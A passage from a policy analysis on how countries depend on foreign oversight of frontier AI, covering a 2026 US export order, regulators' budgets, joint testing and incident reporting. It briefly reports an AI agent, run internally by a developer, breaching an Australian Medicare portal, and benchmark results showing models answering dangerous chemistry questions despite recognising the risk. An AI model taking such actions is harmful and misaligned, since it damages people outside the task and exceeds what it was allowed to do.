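The other reading is that Washington is using access to frontier AI as leverage. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Lutnick said the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. The first organisations to get Mythos 5 back were American, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. In the same weeks the administration was recruiting allies to Pax Silica, its alliance for securing chip supplies and countering Chinese AI. Axios concluded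 that the White House now values allies for what they contribute to winning the AI race.

The order may also have had more to do with Anthropic than with foreigners. In February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's models after it sought limits on their use for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some observers therefore saw the order as further punishment. Others thought Anthropic had invited it by advertising how dangerous Mythos was.

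Christakis explains the 12 June order better than the leverage reading does. The order also took the models from Americans, and the government dropped it within three weeks with no reported concession from any ally, so it probably wasn't meant to put pressure on allies. The leverage reading fits later events better, although the evidence is still mixed. The list of American organisations readmitted first doesn't prove a political purpose, because a cautious regulator would also have started with organisations it could easily check.

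The motive in June matters less to a relying country than the fact that Washington can remove a model with one letter. Every government now knows this, and a later administration could send such a letter for a different reason. Von der Leyen's spokesman seemed to have this in mind on 1 July when, discussing talks with Washington on frontier AI, he said that the EU's "sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation".

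### Federal oversight since July

Ten days before the export order, Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that set up a voluntary system. The National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered". Developers can give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can choose those partners together with officials. The order states that these provisions do not authorise compulsory licensing.

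In practice the system is less voluntary than its text suggests. OpenAI had to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 in June because of government concerns, and it called such reviews unsustainable. Kessler told Congress in July that companies that did not follow the executive order now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". He also said that a letter like the one to Anthropic needs no formal approval from the State, Defense or Energy departments.

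The administration finalised its framework in August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but had not published it by 13 October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system and notes that it is unclear which models it covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. By contrast, anyone abroad can read the safety frameworks that developers must publish under California's SB 53.

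A country relying on this system benefits when developers fix flaws that American testers found. But the executive order bases its threshold on hacking ability, so a model dangerous only in biology, or only in a language few Americans speak, might not meet it. Nobody outside the process can check how thorough the testing is.

Allied access has improved unevenly. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that by September ENISA was testing both Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Britain's institute was one of the first foreign bodies to test the original Mythos, but it too reportedly lacked version 5.1 that month. By October it was testing the latest generation of models.

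The German Marshall Fund proposes a transatlantic working group to resolve disputes over AI export controls before they cause more friction. It thinks allies have some bargaining power because Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea are essential suppliers to the chip industry. A working group could plausibly secure advance notice of future orders. In June, such notice would have let European hospitals and banks switch to another model in time. Allies are much less likely to get a veto, since Commerce did not even need the State Department's approval for the June order.

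## What the cases share, and what they show about the supply of oversight

The June export order left foreign users with a stronger safeguard on the model but no say over when they could use it. In the other cases, outsiders also got some mix of protection and disadvantage.

| Case | What spilled over | Could companies split it by country? | Who paid | Who could see the information | What changed later |
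|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine approvals | Reviews of trials, factory inspections | Hardly, since the product must match the one approved abroad | Companies, through fees | The relying agency, which gets full reports from the company | New Zealand began accepting pairs of foreign approvals in July 2026 |
| Drug prices | New drugs | Prices yes, knowledge no | Mostly American buyers | Economists can see sales, but the 2025–26 deals are largely secret | The United States tied some prices to foreign ones, and Britain agreed to pay more |
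| Data protection | Fewer trackers for a few months, and rights that some firms offered everyone | Yes, by contract or privacy policy | Companies that gave up data | Anyone could read the policies, but few could check the practice | Brazil enforced its own law, and Australia amended its law without a right to object |
| Withheld models and features | X's ban on editing photographs, and little else | Yes for online services, barely for downloadable models | Europeans, through delays | The public saw release dates and the companies' explanations | Regulators clarified the law, and delays became rarer |
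| EU and California safety law | Better tested and secured models, published documents | Hard for training and security, easy for filters | Developers and the two governments | Anyone for published documents, officials for incident reports | The EU began enforcing in August 2026 |
| Australia | Some safer models, but no warning of the Medicare breach | The agent was internal, so product rules did not apply | Australia, which had to deal with the breach | OpenAI, and possibly foreign officials, for the first weeks | Ministers announced a safety regulator in November 2026 |
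| Britain and New Zealand | Foreign safeguards for both, British test results for everyone | A British law could change only the version sold in Britain | British taxpayers for testing, New Zealand very little | Britain's institute, if developers agree | Britain put off its law again, and New Zealand's election settled nothing |
| US export order | A new classifier, and the loss of two models | Not by nationality, probably by location | Anthropic and its users everywhere | The US government and Anthropic | Washington lifted the order and adopted an unpublished framework |

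### Why outsiders gained more in some cases than others

Medicines are the only case in which a relying country can routinely confirm from documents that it is getting the same product the foreign regulator examined. With a chatbot, officials would have to test the service from two places to notice that their version lacked a filter. A small government could make such differences easier to find by requiring developers to declare which safeguards they run locally and which they run only elsewhere. The declaration would take little work to write, and a false one would probably break ordinary consumer law.

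Companies that could divide the market usually did so when the stricter version cost them revenue. Facebook did this with its contracts and Meta with its training data, while Microsoft offered everyone privacy rights that cost it little. A relying country can therefore learn a lot about a foreign rule by asking what the developer would gain from dropping it elsewhere. The developer would gain little from dropping a rule on guarding model weights, since it can't protect the same file for Europeans only.

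Other countries can use a lead regulator's published information without permission, but only while the regulator keeps publishing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US federal body that tests AI models, was recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). By November it had stopped publishing its research, and its officials had been asked to report informally to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Congress had been asking since August why the reports stopped. A foreign health ministry that used them had no right to complain, while a government with a formal agreement to receive findings would at least have had a contact to ask.

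Harm that crosses borders gives a lead regulator a selfish reason to act only if it could reach the regulator's own people, so relying on another country is safest where that country is also a likely victim. In the Medicare breach, the harm went from an American company's agent to an Australian portal. Californians lost nothing, so their legislature had no more selfish reason to worry about it than about Australians' photographs.

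The governments in the last column mostly acted after an embarrassment or a cost that voters could see. Australia announced a regulator after the breach, and the United States acted on drug prices when its president decided that foreigners were taking advantage. Outside medicines, no government in these cases changed its policy because it had calculated how much foreign protection it was getting.

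### Counting the regimes

Five jurisdictions have passed binding duties aimed at the developers of the largest models, and China makes six on a looser definition.

| Jurisdiction | Models covered | Main duties | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Above 10²⁵ operations, or chosen by the Commission | Test, reduce risk, report incidents, secure the model | Enforceable since August |
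| California | Above 10²⁶, with the main duties on developers earning over $500 million | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report incidents | In force since January |
| New York | Much the same as California | Much the same as California | Developers must register by 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois | Above 10²⁶ | As in California, plus outside audits | Starts in January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
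| South Korea | At least 10²⁶ | Manage risk, protect users, report to the science ministry | In force, with most fines deferred |
| China | Generative AI offered to the public | Rules on data, labelling and minors | In force |

About 575 million people live in the first five, or 7% of the world's population. Adding China brings the share to roughly a quarter.

China's place in the table depends on what counts as frontier oversight. *What are the emerging regulations to rein in AI harms?* (Chee, 2026) describes several regulations under the country's internet regulator on the legality of data, content labelling and the protection of minors. These regulations bind companies that build very capable models, but they target different dangers from the hacking and biological weapons that worry California legislators. China's AI Safety Governance Framework comes closer to addressing those dangers,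 but its earlier versions were guidance, not law.

South Korea's duties mostly have little practical effect so far. The law firm Cooley (2026) explains that they apply to foreign systems that affect Korean users or markets. But the International Trade Administration reports that the science ministry is generally deferring investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious harm such as loss of life. A critical IAPP article adds that South Korea set its threshold so high that very few models will meet it.

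Illinois also provides less oversight for now than its statute suggests. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the audit duty, the most demanding part of the law, does not begin until 1 January 2028. Until then, none of the three state laws will require a developer to let an outsider check its work.

The regimes overlap heavily in their requirements. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, the three state laws share nearly identical definitions and enforcement mechanisms. OpenAI has endorsed them as the basis of a de facto national standard. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* mentions a voluntary industry framework designed to fit all three. A fourth state that copied them would therefore add very little.

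The American and European rules overlap less in which models and incidents they cover. CSIS used Epoch AI's figures from May 2026 to count three models above the American computing-power threshold and about fifteen between it and the lower European one. By that count, the EU's strictest duties covered roughly six times as many models. These figures are estimates, because developers seldom disclose how much computing power they use. New York allows 72 hours to report an incident, while the EU's Code of Practice allows two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and fifteen for lesser harm to health. Only the European rules cover large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights, so a country worried about those risks relies on the EU alone.

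CSIS thinks the regimes resemble each other because the same companies, campaign groups and academics worked on all the texts, and it doubts that Europe exported its model. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported California's vetoed bill of 2024 and soon afterwards chaired a group writing the EU's Code. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, helped to write both the Code and the report that shaped SB 53. People from poorer countries were absent. This overlap is a reason not to count the five regimes as five independent safeguards.

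Laws that share authors are likely to have the same gaps, such as the one on testing that the Hugging Face break-in exposed in SB 53 and possibly in the AI Act.

### Staff and money

The EU's AI Office had more than 140 staff in June 2026, over 40 of them in its safety unit, according to a Commission reply reported by Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. A month later, Stan counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives a combined total of 71 for that unit and another that handles regulation and compliance. About 40 more posts should become available there in 2027, which is probably the same expansion as the 38 extra staff that McNeil (2026) reported in July in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*.

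That would bring the two units to about 110 people. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 for general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The Commission also has a panel of 60 independent scientists to advise it.

CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. A director appointed in April lasted only days, the next resigned within months, and the head of its parent institute is now also acting director. IFP, a think tank that wants a bigger centre, puts CAISSI's operating budget at $15 million by including half of a two-year $10 million loan. IFP also estimates that a technical employee costs the government about $350,000 a year in total. At that rate, $10 million would pay for fewer than 30 people, with no money left for computing.

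The administration has asked to raise the centre's budget from $11 million to $28 million in the fiscal year that began in October 2026 (Gates and Szakal, *NIST Budget Update*, 2026). In June a House committee advanced a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). An authorisation does not itself provide the money, and in November the centre's allocation was still $10 million.

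Other governments' testing bodies also have modest budgets. Canada promised its institute C$50 million over five years at its launch in 2024, and Australia promised A$29.9 million for its own in late 2025, before the Medicare breach.

### The case that this is too little

Small public bodies are trying to check some of the richest companies in the world. CAISI has agreements with five developers (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI) to test their models before release. Its basic allocation works out at $2 million per developer. IFP argues that the shortage of resources showed in April, when Anthropic's Mythos appeared. The White House hurriedly assembled a task force, and weeks later the agency that helps protect American power stations and hospitals from hackers still lacked access to the model.

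IFP calculates that the centre would need $84 million a year to do everything the administration's AI Action Plan asks of it. That includes $24.6 million for building tests and $13.7 million for running them and monitoring the industry. The rest covers other duties, computing, contractors and support staff. Some of the tasks, such as promoting American standards, have nothing to do with protecting people abroad. The estimate shows that Washington has not paid for what it asked the centre to do, but it doesn't measure how much safer the world would be if it had.

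Companies do not reliably make up for missing oversight. CSIS cites the Future of Life Institute's 2025 safety index, which found that only three of seven leading firms reported substantive testing for abilities linked to large-scale biological or cyber attacks. Some may have improved since then, but a foreign government could not have relied on all seven.

### The case that one or two capable regulators are enough

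A flaw needs to be found only once if the developer fixes it for everyone, which is why repairs were a best-shot good in the model. Testers are also scarce. If New Zealand hired ten of them away from London, the world would have a second office to run but no more experts. American and European drug regulators nearly always reach the same final decision, so a third full review of the same evidence would rarely change the result.

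UNU's *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, an opinion article by the rector of the United Nations University, points out that extra regimes also add to legal costs, which weigh most heavily on start-ups. AEI defends the light American approach on other grounds, arguing that compulsory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. If that is correct, regulators need people to read companies' disclosures more than they need laboratories, and every regulator can read the same published safety framework.

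The word "capable" is the weak point in this case, because CAISSI lost two directors and stopped publishing within a year, and countries that had counted on it had no substitute of their own. AEI's argument also depends on someone comparing a developer's published commitments with its conduct, which requires access to more than what the developer publishes.

### What each side would have to show

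How often a second tester finds something the first missed is a better measure of whether there is enough oversight than staff numbers or the number of laws, neither of which can settle the question.

Suppose two institutes examine the same model separately. One finds 20 dangerous flaws, the other finds 15, and ten are on both lists. The second institute found half of the flaws the first one found, so it probably catches about half of all the flaws there are, which implies a total of 30. Together they have found 25, which leaves five for a third institute to find. If only three flaws were on both lists, the same reasoning would give a total of 100, with 68 still undiscovered. Biologists estimate fish populations this way, from the proportion of marked fish in a second catch.

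Those who think two regulators are enough would have to show that the flaws the two institutes find largely overlap, that the developer fixes them in every country, and that the institutes look for problems that mainly affect outsiders. A large overlap would be less reassuring if both teams used the same software and methods, because they would tend to find the same flaws and miss the same ones.

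Those who think the supply of oversight is too small would have to show that the overlap is small, or point to failures that more testing or stronger rules would have caught. The Medicare breach is a weak example, because OpenAI was running the agent internally and testing institutes may not have had a chance to examine it. It is better evidence for stronger duties on developers than for larger institutes. Governments already test some models jointly and could publish the overlap with little effort.

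### Warning the country that was harmed

The easiest contribution a relying country can make is information. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues expect many governments to want incident reports when models cause serious harm within their borders. But California has no provision for sending its reports abroad, the EU can share its reports only under an agreement, and Australia and Britain are each planning a reporting duty of their own. If every government set a separate duty, a developer whose agent had entered computers in twenty countries might have to file twenty reports, each with its own deadline.

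Nuclear safety offers a simpler design. Five months after the Chernobyl explosion in 1986, governments adopted a convention that obliges a country that has a serious accident to notify any states the accident may affect, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. In an AI version, the developer could file one report with its lead regulator, which would forward it to every affected government. California would need to change its statute to allow this, and each participating government would have to name a contact who is available day and night.

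Countries that rely on foreign regulators would also have to send reports. A hospital in Nairobi may be the first to notice a failure that the foreign regulator's tests missed, and by reporting it, Kenya would supply part of the oversight it uses.

As in the Medicare case, a duty to notify has no effect until the developer has found the incident. A warning about an unrepaired flaw is also useful to attackers, so the United States would not send one to every government. The scheme would probably begin among allies, which would leave out many of the countries with the least capacity of their own.

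### Testing together and sharing the bill

Countries now test AI models together mainly through the international network of AI safety institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. American, British and Singaporean experts led the first joint exercise, on Meta's Llama 3.1. Meta had published the model's weights, so the testers did not need its permission. A later exercise covered ten languages, including Swahili, Farsi and Telugu. A lead regulator has little reason to do this kind of multilingual testing alone.

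The network has no formula for dividing costs, so each member contributes what it chooses and still has an incentive to free-ride. Olson and Zeckhauser's remedy was to share costs in proportion to benefits. If the members jointly funded a centre at IFP's figure of $84 million and divided the bill in proportion to the size of their economies, Australia would pay roughly $2.4 million a year. New Zealand, if it joined, would pay a little over $300,000, less than the cost of one technical employee in Washington. The United States would pay about $39 million, nearly four times what it now gives its own centre, and would be the member most likely to refuse.

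Sharing tests is harder than sharing results. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and dangerous uses. CAISSI developed the set with Scale AI, and PhD-level reviewers checked it. Scale tested about 30 advanced models, which answered correctly about half the time, and the best scored roughly 67%. The models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous, a finding that every health and chemicals regulator can use.

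Test questions lose value as they spread, because models learn from widely circulated tests and their scores then mean little. Scale's policy chief told FedScoop that the developers had to keep the material unseen for this reason. A test set is therefore not a pure public good. Ten governments could share the results freely while only a few held the questions, or each could write a private set on a different subject. The second arrangement would let small countries contribute without duplicating others' work.

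The partnership also shows that paying for testing can give a government a say in what gets tested. When Scale asked where to begin, the government chose chemistry. Countries that pay nothing towards testing have no such choice, and would have to hope that someone else picks the risks they care about.

### Recognition on conditions

The three American state laws already contain a form of conditional recognition. According to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026), California, New York and Illinois can accept compliance with a federal rule at least as strict as their own, and a developer opts in by filing a declaration. California and New York allow this only for incident reports, while Illinois also allows it for safety frameworks and outside audits. Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by September, so the provisions were written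 largely for federal rules that did not yet exist.

These state laws recognise rules from their own country, but a foreign government could borrow the design. Its best feature is that a developer that breaks the federal rule also breaks state law. If New Zealand wrote the EU's Code into its law in the same way, a developer that broke its commitments under the Code would be liable in New Zealand too, and a local court could act even if the Commission did not. Much of the evidence the court would need would be in the AI Office's files, so New Zealand would also need an agreement to see it.

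If a country accepted compliance with any existing regime, developers would choose the laxest, which at present might mean South Korea's during its grace period. It would be sensible to recognize a regime only if its regulator is enforcing the rules. The relying country would have to review that from time to time, as the European Commission does with other countries' data protection.

Countries also have little to recognise yet, because no authority approves individual frontier models. UNU's article proposes that developers keep "governance passports", auditable records of how they train, test and monitor a model, and that countries recognise certificates based on shared international standards. A passport would need an issuer that both governments trusted. The Illinois audits may be the first usable equivalent in 2028, if the law or the developers let foreign officials read them.

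Recognition by itself saves the relying country money and gives the lead regulator nothing, so any benefit to the regulator would have to come from the conditions attached to recognition. The AI Office could share confidential findings with governments that send it incident reports or lend it testers, and give others only the published summaries.
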